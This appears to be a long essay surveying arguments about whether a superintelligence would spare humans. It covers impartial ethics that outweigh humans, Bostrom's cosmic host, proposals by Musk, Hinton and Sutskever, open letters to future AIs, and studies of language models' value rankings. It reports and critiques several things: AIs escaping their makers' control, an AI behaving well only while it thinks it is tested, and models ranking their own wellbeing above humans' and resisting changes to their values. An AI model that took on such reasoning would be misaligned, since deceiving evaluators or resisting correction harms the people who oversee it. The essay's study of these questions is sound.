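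A superintelligence's initial goals may therefore matter more than what it later learns. Bostrom argues in his 2006 article that a superintelligence with a clearly defined friendly goal would not deliberately give it up, because a friend who plans to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The paperclip maker would likewise keep its goal, since losing interest in paperclips would be bad for paperclips. Bostrom admits that this may not apply to minds like ours, which have many competing desires and no obvious top goal. If an AI had a similar mix of desires, moral argument would have more chance of changing it, for better or worse.

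### If it were good

Even if all three steps hold and the superintelligence is morally perfect, humans would not necessarily do well. Dung notes in a footnote that a moral superintelligence might cause our extinction if that were morally good, and adds that we probably ought not to resist. Singer gave much the same answer when Williams asked which side we would be on.

This would take no hostility to humans, just impartiality and a large number of other beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong combine two claims that many people accept, or could accept without being eccentric:

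- How much moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain.
- Many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity for such states.

There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so if most of them have that capacity, together they count for as much as 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>13</sup> humans. There are about 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> humans, so insects would matter more than 1,000 times as much as we do. Someone who gave the second claim only a 10% chance of being true, and otherwise gave insects no weight, would still expect them to matter more than 100 times as much.

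The same arithmetic affects individual choices. If a runaway trolley is about to hit either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, and each ant counts for a millionth of a person, the colony counts for ten people. An impartial driver who accepted both claims would steer towards your neighbour.

In their review of three recent books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find that the writers keep approaching conclusions like this one and then backing away. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch says we should take proportionate precautions to protect animals that might be able to suffer, with panels of citizens deciding what is proportionate. Such panels would be very unlikely to think it proportionate to demolish London to save the insects and other animals that die there every year. The reviewers imagine giving the same job to a visiting alien who knew our science and the range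 of our moral views, and they doubt that the alien would give humans as much priority as the panels would.

Birch also thinks it is usually safer to credit a being with feelings it lacks than to deny feelings it has. The reviewers answer that we can't decide which mistake to avoid just by being cautious. A cautious person might save the ants in case they can suffer, or save the neighbour because we know he can.

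In *The Moral Circle*, Jeff Sebo takes seriously the views that all beings with moral status have an equal stake in life, so that the best possible ant life matters as much as the best possible elephant life, and that we can add up the value of separate lives. If both are true, two ants outweigh a stranger. Sebo thinks humans may still put humans first for now, because we have bonds with one another, know better how to help each other, and have to look after ourselves if we are going to help anyone else. In the long run, he thinks, we might have a duty to live mainly to serve other beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wonder whether this might mean working as caretakers on a planet covered with computers that had a 1% chance of containing a hundred trillion happy minds. On a simple calculation, that would be worth as much as a trillion happy minds for certain.

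Sebo's reasons for putting humans first are reasons for human agents. A superintelligence might know how to help ants as well as it knew how to help us, and it wouldn't need us to be healthy to do so. If those reasons are what protects people from an impartial ethics, most of the protection disappears when the impartial agent isn't human. As with universalist aliens, a rule against killing the innocent would protect us better. It would forbid diverting a trolley onto your neighbour, but it wouldn't require anyone to spend money on him rather than on the ants.

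Rights are also not a complete answer if AIs have them too. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a second pair of claims, that any being able to deliberate consciously as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, and that AIs will soon be able to. AIs are easy to copy, so if each copy had a vote, one program could outvote a few thousand people by copying itself overnight.

The reviewers argue only that certain principles seem to require sacrificing humans, not that we should do it, and they leave readers to accept the conclusion or reject the principles. Many people would reject the principles, because they are surer that it is wrong to kill a neighbour for the sake of ants than they are of any theory about insect welfare. A superintelligence might reason in the same way, but it might equally see our certainty as bias towards our own species.

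### Minds that matter more than people

Humans could also lose out to a single being with higher moral status than any of them. Most people think a person has higher moral status than a mouse because of some ability the mouse lacks, such as the ability to act on reasons. If a superintelligence had far more of that ability, its moral status might exceed ours as ours exceeds a mouse's.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, writing about drugs and genetic changes that could improve human minds, doubts that they could give anyone a higher moral status than a person's. According to *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, he treats being a person as a threshold. A mouse that acquired the ability to reason about what to do would cross it and gain a person's status. A person who became ten times better at reasoning would gain no further status, because everyone above the threshold is equal. We already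 treat a brilliant surgeon as having no stronger right to life than her least able patient.

The threshold is convenient for us, and critics have asked why there should be only one. On this account, a person's status falls if she loses enough of her ability to reason, but no gain in that ability ever raises it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to say that humans are just above the only line that matters. They add that someone who would reasonably sacrifice ten million ants to save a human might have to make large human sacrifices to spare a superior being a modest harm.

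The suspicion alone doesn't refute Buchanan, since a convenient belief may be true. Respect for persons may also depend on a threshold. An adult either has the capacity to consent to an operation or doesn't, and greater intelligence doesn't make her consent count for more. But a threshold that makes sense for consent may not make sense for welfare. If a superintelligence could suffer a thousand times more intensely than a human, its pain would count for more under a theory based on interests, even if its status was the same as ours.

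The philosopher Nicholas Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* gives an inductive argument for moral statuses higher than that of persons. Agar thinks that beings who lack a status can't adequately describe what it takes to have it. A mouse, for example, has no idea what a person has that it lacks. So if a status above persons existed, we would expect to be unable to describe it. This removes one objection to higher statuses but gives little positive support for them, because we would also be unable to describe them if they didn't exist. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating beings with a higher status.

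It isn't obvious how the arrival of beings with higher moral status than ours would hurt us. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, discusses the fear that it would become permissible to harm ordinary people in some cases where it isn't now. Similarly, the arrival of humans didn't change what mice were or how much their pain mattered, but it meant that harming mice might be justified for the sake of humans, as many people think it is in medical research. Douglas thinks Buchanan's answer to this fear fails, and proposes another. One possible answer is that weaker protection doesn't always leave someone worse off. A pet dog has fewer rights than its owner but a more comfortable life than a wolf, though this won't reassure people who don't want to live as pets.

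All this assumes that the superintelligence would be conscious or matter morally for some other reason. Otherwise, it could not have a higher moral status than anyone.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

So far the superintelligence has had to work out what is right on its own. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom suggests that it might also have to consider the norms of much older and more powerful beings. He calls them the cosmic host, and he counts any other universes as part of the cosmos.

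Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several different ways in which one could:

| Possible host | Why it might exist |
|---|---|
| Someone running a simulation | We may be living inside a computer simulation, and then somebody built it |
| Civilisations in our universe | If the universe is infinite, or very large, it almost certainly contains some that are far more advanced than ours |
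| Civilisations in other universes | Some physical theories imply that there are vast numbers of other universes |
| A god or gods | Some religions are committed to one |
| A superintelligence that humans build | It might one day have influence on this scale |

He doesn't rely on there being aliens nearby. He thinks it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains any, which fits the estimates by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord.

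Any one of these would count as a host, so it is fairly easy to believe that one exists. But they have little in common. Whoever runs a simulation we live in could shut it down at any time, whereas a civilisation beyond the observable universe can't even send us a message. The case for the host's existence is therefore very little evidence of what it can do to us or for us.

Bostrom suggests that a distant host might still influence us indirectly. Suppose we care about the welfare of animals everywhere, and a civilisation we will never interact with has animals of its own. It may be able to predict how beings like us behave. If it treats its animals better whenever it predicts that we would respect its wishes, we have a reason to respect those wishes. This reason is peculiar, and it depends on whether we can guess what the civilisation wants and how it would respond.

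Bostrom describes several ways in which hosts could come to share norms, even if there are many of them with opposed aims. Advanced societies might all end up with similar values, either because sufficiently enlightened people tend to agree or because only a few ways of organising such a society are stable. Hosts with different values could also bargain when they met, or settle on a rule without meeting by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies may want the same rule, just as two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would force them to stop.

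Agreement might also arise in a less encouraging way. Perhaps nearly all civilisations that fail to control their AIs fail in the same way and end up with AIs that share a goal. If so, much of the host might consist of machines that escaped their makers' control.

### Reasons to respect its norms

We have a prudential reason to respect the host's norms, because what happens to us may depend on whether we do. Bostrom also offers three kinds of moral reason.

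The first is that cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. In that case, they would be right by definition, just as the rules of chess are the right rules for playing chess.

The second is that ordinary morality often tells us to go along with other people. If the other passengers in your sleeping compartment have all asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to keep it shut. A guest should usually follow the house rules, even odd ones. An immigrant may have a reason to obey a mildly harmful law that she had no part in making.

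The third is that the host may know more about ethics than we do. If there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinions, Bostrom asks, why should our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, be a better judge of them than the typical member of the host, which surpasses us in nearly every other kind of knowledge?

This last reason is the argument from knowledge again, applied to aliens. It partly avoids the difficulty about motivation, because we could learn from an expert who didn't follow his own advice, such as a doctor who smokes but is right about smoking. But we would be guessing at the host's norms, which may express what its members want rather than what they know to be right, just as a doctor who owned a tobacco company might speak from financial interest rather than medical knowledge.

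Bostrom warns against focusing exclusively on our own species, and says it may also be objectionable and unwise to insist that our own norms prevail no matter the consequences. He compares these attitudes to selfishness and to the arrogance of someone who tramples on social norms because he is sure he is right. He adds that they would arguably be worse because we are currently so inferior to the members of the host.

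The comparison is tentative, and it is a better criticism of some attitudes than of others. A newcomer who insists that the whole village adopt his customs is arrogant, but one who asks the villagers not to demolish his house isn't, however unimportant he is. Humans who want to survive are asking for much less than Bostrom's arrogant person demands. Bostrom's remark about inferiority also seems out of place, because being weaker or less clever than one's neighbours is not usually a reason to have less say in whether one lives.

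### Where the argument could fail

Bostrom wrote the paper in outline, as a draft, and left some of the steps implicit. The argument needs at least these assumptions:

1. A host exists.
2. Its members are rational in a sense that lets us reason about what they would do.
3. They can coordinate with one another over enormous distances.
4. They have lasting preferences about what happens in places they don't control, including ours.
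5. Those preferences give us reasons to act.
6. We, or a superintelligence we build, could find out what they are.

The second could fail because minds may be well adapted to their surroundings without resembling ours. Octopuses solve problems well, but they don't make agreements. An alien descended from similar animals might do well in its world without ever needing the idea of a rule.

Coordination is hard when a message takes a hundred thousand years to cross a galaxy and nobody can check whether a distant partner is keeping its side of a bargain. Minds can avoid the delay by predicting one another's choices, but this works best when they think alike. You can probably predict your twin's choices more easily than those of an intelligent cloud of gas.

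The fourth assumption excludes civilisations that leave others alone. An ancient civilisation might have decided that interfering with others was wrong, or lost interest in the outside world. It might also be waiting a few billion years for the universe to cool, because computers will run more efficiently then.

The fifth looks safest if we count reasons of self-interest, but a reason of self-interest is not a duty. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection has an excellent reason to pay but isn't obliged to. A norm is something that several parties expect of one another. If one member of the host were so powerful that it could impose any rule with almost no effort, its rules would be more like the gang's, and Bostrom's talk of guests and good citizens wouldn't describe our position. His moral reasons would then be weaker, though we might have even more reason to be afraid.

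The last step depends on information that may be out of reach. A superintelligence might not be able to work out whether there was a host by intelligence alone, any more than someone in a windowless room could work out whether it was raining. Testing how today's language models answer dilemmas about the host doesn't show what a host would want. And for any host that we can imagine wanting one thing, we can imagine another that wants the opposite. Bostrom suggests that we can still ask how a matter would look to a disinterested observer, or to beings with a different evolutionary origin, and that we should keep our options open until we know more. This is good advice whether or not there is a host, so the case for following it depends little on the host.

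If each of the six assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a 26% chance of offending the beings that govern the cosmos would be worth considering.

### Whether the host would protect us

If there is a host and it has norms, a superintelligence that respected them would be what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen, one that is cooperative, lawful and considerate of the host's interests. But he describes humans mostly as parents with a duty to bring the superintelligence up properly, and he doesn't say that the norms would require it to look after humans.

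Norms can protect creatures that had no part in making them. Countries voted to pause commercial whaling, which protected whales, but they did so for their own reasons, and the whales would have had no way to contest a vote that went the other way. We would be in a similar position unless the host counted us as members.

Whether a wiser mind's ethics favoured humans might depend on how it allocated votes. Bostrom lists possible systems, such as one vote for each person, each civilisation, each joule of available energy, or each simple computing operation. Older or more powerful civilisations might also have extra votes. Eight billion humans would have a very small share under most of these systems. They would do well only if every civilisation had the same vote and there weren't many civilisations. Bostrom says we shouldn't insist on the system that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order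 is different.

Some of his suggestions are more hopeful. The host might care about the welfare of individuals in places it doesn't control. It might also prefer our values to those of a typical runaway AI, because humans are easily satisfied. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies, which would make us easier to live with than a neighbour who wants them all. The host might therefore hope that we build an AI that shares our values. Bostrom also thinks the host's citizens might be allowed to use some of their resources as they please.

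But the host's interest in easily satisfied neighbours doesn't require those neighbours to be human. Bostrom notes that it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence a modest goal, or to make it agreeable to the host in some other way, than to make it want exactly what humans want. A superintelligence that wanted only to run a few star systems, and had no interest in people, might suit the host very well. One that was completely loyal to the host would shut itself down if it thought the host would prefer that, and we would have no reason to expect it to care more about our existence than its own.

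A superintelligence might also ignore the norms. Bostrom expects it to follow them when that is prudent, but says that if the reasons are moral, its compliance may depend on whether it has moral motives. This again raises the question of whether knowing what is right would motivate it. Without moral motives, it would spare us for the host's sake only if it expected to gain by sparing us or suffer if it didn't, and the host would have to care about us enough to arrange that.

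So it matters who the members are. If they are mostly wise old civilisations that remember being weak, they may have agreed on some protection for beings in our position. If they are mostly AIs that escaped their makers and share a goal, Bostrom thinks they may well prefer that the next AI escape too. It would be odd for such AIs to have adopted a rule against destroying one's makers.

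## Proposals for an AI that would want humans to survive

People who build AIs can try to choose what those AIs will want, which nobody on Earth can do for the members of a cosmic host. Several prominent people in the field have proposed goals or motives that they think would lead a superintelligence to keep humans alive.

Proposals for an AI that would want humans to survive mix predicting with building. The charge of anthropocentrism applies to a prediction that a mind will value humans if it assumes that everyone finds humans as fascinating or precious as humans find themselves. Someone trying to build such a mind need not assume this, just as a carpenter can make doors to fit people without thinking that human height is a universal standard. The developer does have to worry about whether training can produce a mind that cares about us and goes on caring.

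### Musk's curious AI

In April 2023, Elon Musk said he wanted to start an AI that "tries to understand the nature of the universe", and that he thought it would see people as an interesting part of that universe and decide not to annihilate them (Taipei Times, 2023). By July he had founded a company, xAI, to build it. He said that to a superintelligence, humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity", and probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined (Fortune, 2023). He preferred this approach to programming an AI with morality because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

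In February 2026 Musk restated the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected human intelligence to become less than 1% of all intelligence, and thought it foolish to assume that humans could stay in control. But he argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity. Patel pointed out that humans are also trying to understand the universe and have not helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that we have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees, although we could have exterminated them.

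Patel then asked whether humans were really the most interesting thing that an AI could do with their atoms. Musk replied that "we're more interesting than rocks", which is true but doesn't show that we're the most interesting option. His better reply was that by killing everyone, the AI would gain only slightly more identical robots and lose all the information in humanity's future. This argument works only if humans are different from robots and take few resources to keep, but it doesn't require them to be better than everything else.

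But the same reasoning gives an AI little reason to keep most humans. If one more identical robot adds almost no variety, the eight-billionth human doesn't add much either. A mind that wanted variety might keep a few thousand people chosen for their differences, as a botanical garden keeps a few plants of each kind. Patel also suggested that the AI could make a million varieties of robot, give them their own star systems and leave humans on Earth.

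In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander objected that scientists' interest in fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He argued that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest once it had learned what it wanted, just as scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest might take fewer resources than leaving human society alone.

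Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, argued in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the easiest way for an AI to find out where humanity will go is to make sure that humanity goes nowhere. He also thought that Musk's confidence that an AI would find us interesting amounted to human exceptionalism, since Musk gave no good reason why the AI couldn't make something more interesting. That objection is fair if the AI has to choose between us and the most interesting alternative. It is less fair as a reply to the claim that we are worth the few resources we would use, but an AI could accept that claim and still keep only a sample of us.

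Musk gave another reason to think us interesting. According to CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, he said that we have seen no evidence of consciousness anywhere else, which suggests that ours is "extremely rare". But he also expects nearly all future intelligence to be artificial, and hopes that it will be conscious. If both happen, consciousness will be common and this reason to keep us will be much weaker.

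He told Patel that these were probabilities, not certainties, and that he would also remind Grok, xAI's model, who its "daddy" was. The reminder is a different proposal, because the AI is meant to favour humans for their relationship to it, even if they turn out to be boring.

### Hinton's AI mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed building AI that would want humans to survive. He thought companies were wrong to try to keep AIs submissive, because systems much smarter than us would find ways around our controls (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent*, CNN). The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", he said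 (American University, *Hinton and AI*, 2025).

Geoffrey Hinton developed the idea in 2026. In Toronto, he said that AIs should care more about us than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect us from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*. He called this "the best I can do here, so far". In Tenerife on 20 October, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, he compared an AI that could rewrite its own code to a mother whose baby cries at night. She may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows that the baby would suffer.

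Under Hinton's plan, humans do well because the AI loves them as a mother loves her child. His case doesn't depend on humans being superior. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he complained that "we really think we're special" and don't want to share that with machines. In Tenerife, he said people deny chickens rights because they think they're smarter than chickens. He questioned whether intelligence should decide who has more rights, since humans may soon not be the smartest.

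His argument about rewriting code resembles Bostrom's point that a friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. It gives a reason to think that an AI that already cared about humans would keep caring. But an AI that cared in a slightly wrong way would have the same reason to stay as it was, so developers might have only one chance to get its values right.

Some critics doubt that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Qubit's *Az AI keresztapja szerint anyai ösztönökkel kellene ellátnunk az AI-t* (2025), which partly follows the American website Futurism, says that mothers often learn to bond with their babies over time, and that the idea of an automatic maternal instinct owes a lot to stereotypes about women. This may help Hinton's proposal a little, because AIs are also trained by a kind of learning, and if human parents learn to love their children, an AI might learn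 something similar. But pregnancy and parenthood also change parents' brains, and nobody knows what would have the same effect in a machine.

Hinton says researchers must work on giving AI maternal instincts, but admits he doesn't know how to do it. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into shaping these instincts. Natural selection was also very effective at removing neglect, because babies whose parents neglected them usually died and left no descendants. Developers have no comparable test for a superintelligence, since they can't find out how it treats helpless humans until humans are helpless.

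Even an instinct that natural selection has favored can be misdirected. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times her own size because the chick's open beak and begging calls trigger her to feed it. Similarly, developers might reward an AI whenever people seemed safe and content. The AI could then come to care about the signs of contentment, and a superintelligence might find easier ways to produce those signs than looking after people.

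The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a more basic objection. Glavcom's *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот* reports his reply to Hinton that language models are not beings and only imitate the language of beings. If so, a model might talk like a mother without having a mother's motives. The missing motives wouldn't matter if the model reliably took care of people anyway, but imitation is reliable only in situations like those in the training data, and those data contain no mothers with the powers of a superintelligence.

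We might dislike the result even if the plan worked. A baby has some control over when its mother gets up, but none over where it lives or whether it has an operation. Most babies eventually grow up and make these decisions themselves. Hinton wrote on one of his slides in Toronto that the AI should want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential", which suggests that we never would. Fei-Fei Li, another AI pioneer and an old friend of his, called maternal AI "the wrong way to frame it", according to a CNN story reprinted by Fanatical Futurist (2025). She wants AI that protects people's dignity and agency instead, according to The Digital Speaker's *The Godfather of AI Says Obedience Won’t Save Us*.

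Hinton could answer that living like pampered infants is better than extinction, and most people would agree. But mothers usually put their own children before other people's, and an AI brought up by one company or government might regard only some humans as its children.

### Sutskever's care for sentient life

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that companies should aspire to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than building one that cared only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. People understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, since this is efficient, and he thinks our empathy, including for animals, emerges from this. An AI might come to care about others in the same way.

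Sutskever's proposal is a form of impartial concern, so it doesn't need humans to be special. But his claim that such an AI would be easier to build is a prediction, and it relies on human brains as a guide to artificial ones. It could fail if AIs aren't sentient, because they would have no feelings of their own to project onto us. It could also fail if they are sentient, because a mind that understands others by analogy with itself will probably find it easiest to understand minds like its own, which would be other AIs.

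Human empathy is also a mixed example. Sutskever conceded that one might think humans have too little empathy for animals. Someone who understands other people's feelings well can use that understanding to comfort them or to cheat them.

Patel objected that there will eventually be trillions and then quadrillions of AIs, so humans would be a tiny fraction of sentient beings. He suggested that caring about all sentient life may be the wrong goal if the aim is for humans to have some control over the future. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider.

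How much the numbers matter depends on how the AI divides resources among the minds it cares about. With a quadrillion AIs, eight billion humans would be about eight in every million minds, leaving out animals. If each mind got an equal share of the Sun's light, humans together would still have about 18,000 times as much as now falls on the Earth, so even a small minority could live very well. We would do badly if the AI gave the light to whichever minds could turn it into the most happiness, and we have already seen how easily other beings could outweigh us on that kind of calculation. Equal shares would also not give us the control Patel was asking about, because such a small minority would rarely win a vote.

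Sutskever warned that if a sufficiently powerful system cared for sentient life in a very single-minded way, "we might not like the results". He therefore wanted to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but he wasn't sure how. He thought things could go well for quite some time if the first few very powerful systems cared about sentient life. For the longer run, he suggested that people might become part AI, through something like an advanced brain implant, so that they would understand whatever their AIs understood. He said he didn't like this solution. It would also be a strange way of preserving humans, since people who disliked the idea might have to choose between changing and losing their say.

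### Letters to a future AI

Other writers have addressed a superintelligence directly. In *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) ask a machine that neither loves nor hates humans to spare them. They drew on Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* and hoped their letter would end up in the data that developers use to train AIs. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter as the *Epistle to the Successors* to make it less human-centred.

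Both letters appeal mainly to the reader's own interests:

- The AI will know more later, and may find a use for humans that it can't yet foresee.
- Other powerful agents, including aliens, may be readier to trust an AI that respected the lives and property of its makers.
- Its makers may have hidden a trap in its programming, or may be testing it in a simulation.
- It may one day create agents of its own, and will be safer if creations don't destroy their creators.
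- It may be mistaken about what its own goals are.

None of these reasons depends on humans being special. An AI built by unusually clever beavers would have the same reasons to spare beavers. Chakrabarti adds others that come closer to special pleading. He suggests that humans may be the only beings that generate meaning, apart perhaps from the AI and its immediate predecessors, and that the AI could show off the Earth to aliens as "an exquisite ornament". He admits that he may be flattering us, that human bias remains in the letter, and that the exercise is probably "quixotic".

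These reasons can persuade only an AI that wants something our survival would help it get. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, a similar letter, accepts this limit. It doesn't try to change the machine's final goal, only to show that humans would be useful in pursuing it. Such a machine would keep us only as long as we were useful. Someone on the forum LessWrong answered Miller and colleagues in the voice of a machine that wanted only to make squiggles. It would spare humans while it was unsure whether they might be useful, but it expected to settle the question soon.

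An AI could also accept the letter's reasons and still treat us badly. The first reason is to keep its options open, which it could do with frozen embryos and a library. Miller and colleagues partly concede this, since they ask an AI that is determined to kill us to make sure first that it can bring us back. Another LessWrong commenter worried that the letter might save us from extinction but lead to a future of suffering, because its arguments don't clearly favour lives worth living. This is a little unfair, because Miller and colleagues also ask that humans live at least as well as they do now. An AI that wanted to impress aliens or pass a test would have some reason to treat us well, though one that wanted only to preserve its options wouldn't.

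The suggestion that the AI may be in a simulation could backfire. An AI that believed this would have a reason to behave well until it was sure nobody was testing it, and then do as it liked. Hinton calls a similar worry the "Volkswagen effect", after the company that rigged its cars to pass emissions tests.

Several commenters asked what anyone could tell a superintelligence that it didn't already know. Turchin had replied to similar objections to his own message. He said he was writing to a young AI, cleverer than humans but still improving, and that his arguments would do no harm if it had already thought of them. Another critic told him that an AI would notice that he was keen to defend his conclusion whether or not it was true. This would give the AI reason to distrust his word, but not to reject arguments it could check for itself.

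A letter might also have an effect without persuading anyone. One LessWrong commenter saw an "outside chance" that such texts would influence what an AI came to care about by being part of its training data. But the letter would be a few pages among trillions of words, and a counter-letter on LessWrong uses the same form to argue the opposite.

### Whether anyone can build such a mind

| Proposal | What developers must build | What they must also predict |
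|---|---|---|
| Curious AI | A reliable wish to understand the universe | That this wish is best served by keeping humans, and keeping them well |
| AI mothers | Lasting care for humans | That its idea of care will suit us |
| Care for sentient life | Concern for everyone who can feel | That humans will do well among far more numerous minds |
| Letters | A mind that takes notice of them | That it wants something our survival would serve |

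Hinton's plan depends the least on predicting whether an AI's goals would favour humans, because developers would build the AI to care about humans specifically. The charge of anthropocentrism therefore does little to weaken this plan, but the plan is also the hardest to carry out. Musk's plan has the opposite problem, because the desire it relies on might not favour humans even if developers could instil it.

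Alexander doubted that developers could train an AI to have the goal they intended. They reward an AI for some actions and penalise it for others, but many different goals would lead to the same rewarded actions. He imagined an AI that passes every test of curiosity by discovering lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate what it studies. An AI that had passed every test of motherly care could have a mistaken goal in the same way.

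Alexander therefore thought that developers should first learn to make AIs follow orders. People can tell an obedient AI to be curious, and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but an AI that is only curious has no reason to listen. Hinton thinks that obedience won't last once machines are much cleverer than we are. Both could be right, because Alexander was writing mainly about systems that people can still correct. Developers would then have a limited time, while AIs still obey, to work out how to make them care about people.

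Hinton also warned in 2026 that you can't build intelligence and assume that goodness will follow, and that people have to cultivate it from the start (HuffPost, *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*). He asked whether you would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Developers at least know how to choose better training texts. But a child who has read only nice books may still grow up to be unkind, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would put human safety first.

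Musk and Hinton both treat the arrival of much cleverer machines as more or less inevitable. The AI safety advocate Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the idea that our only chance is for an AI to decide we are worth taking along. People can still press their governments for an international ban on developing superintelligence, and Hinton himself has called for one. Most of the people trying to build such a machine already want humans to survive, and a commenter on the 2023 letter asked why it was a plea to a machine that didn't exist yet instead of to them.

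## How current language models rank humans

Researchers can question today's commercial language models about humans, but they can't yet question a superintelligence. The models' answers are almost no evidence of how aliens would see us, because any alien species developed without human influence. Nearly everything about a language model comes from humans. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human authors, and then train it further to give answers that human raters like.

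So humans have a special place in how these AIs are made, whether or not they have one in the universe. This is part of the case for Christiano's claim that training could produce a little kindness.

### What a model could learn from human writing

Coming from humans doesn't guarantee that a model will care about them. Human writing includes both love letters and the account books of slave traders, and a model is trained to predict both.

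The writing that models learn from also has no single outlook. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out that training data mix sources with very different values, and that Reddit users, for example, are quite unlike the general population. They also cite evidence that the later stage of training mostly changes a model's style and leaves its values largely unchanged.

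Human raters can't guarantee concern either, since a model can earn high marks from them just by sounding considerate.

Even a model that absorbed people's values accurately might draw the wrong lesson from them. Most human authors put humans first. A model could learn from this to put humans first, to put its own kind first, or to favour whoever is cleverest, since people often cite intelligence as a reason for ranking themselves above pigs. These lessons lead to the same choice between a human and a pig, but may lead to different choices between a human and an AI.

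### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to work out language models' priorities from thousands of forced choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

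They then gave each outcome a score that varies a little from one occasion to the next, with an average *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The chance that a model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a normal curve to the left of a point. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should pick *x* about 76% of the time. A computer finds the scores that best fit the answers. If no scores fit well, the model has no consistent ranking.

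The scores fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences (preferring outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A) in under 1% of the triples sampled.

*Utility Engineering* compared how models value lives by asking them about different numbers of people from different groups. It fitted a curve for each group, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of people, and used the curves to calculate how many members of one group a model would trade for one member of another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

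These ratios may exaggerate the underlying preferences. In an invented example, multiplying the number of lives by ten raises a model's score by only 0.23, and one Japanese life scores 0.23 higher than one American life. The exchange rate is then ten to one. But if each score has a standard deviation of 1, the model would pick the Japanese life over the American one only about 56% of the time. A slight preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate when the number of people has little effect on the model's choices.

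Larger models were more strongly opposed to AIs gaining power by force, which is encouraging. They were also less willing to have their values changed, which is a concern if their developers have made a mistake.

### Whether a model has one ranking

The rankings barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation and labels, or put the questions after long passages of unrelated computer code. But none of these changes gave the model a different task.

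Trhlik and colleagues therefore asked similar questions and had each model choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, animals saved and AIs avoiding shutdown, and collected 122,500 choices from each of five models. Including a second experiment on how models rank countries, they collected over 1.2 million choices in total.

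The broad order held across tasks, with saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was about two and a half times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled from one task to another.

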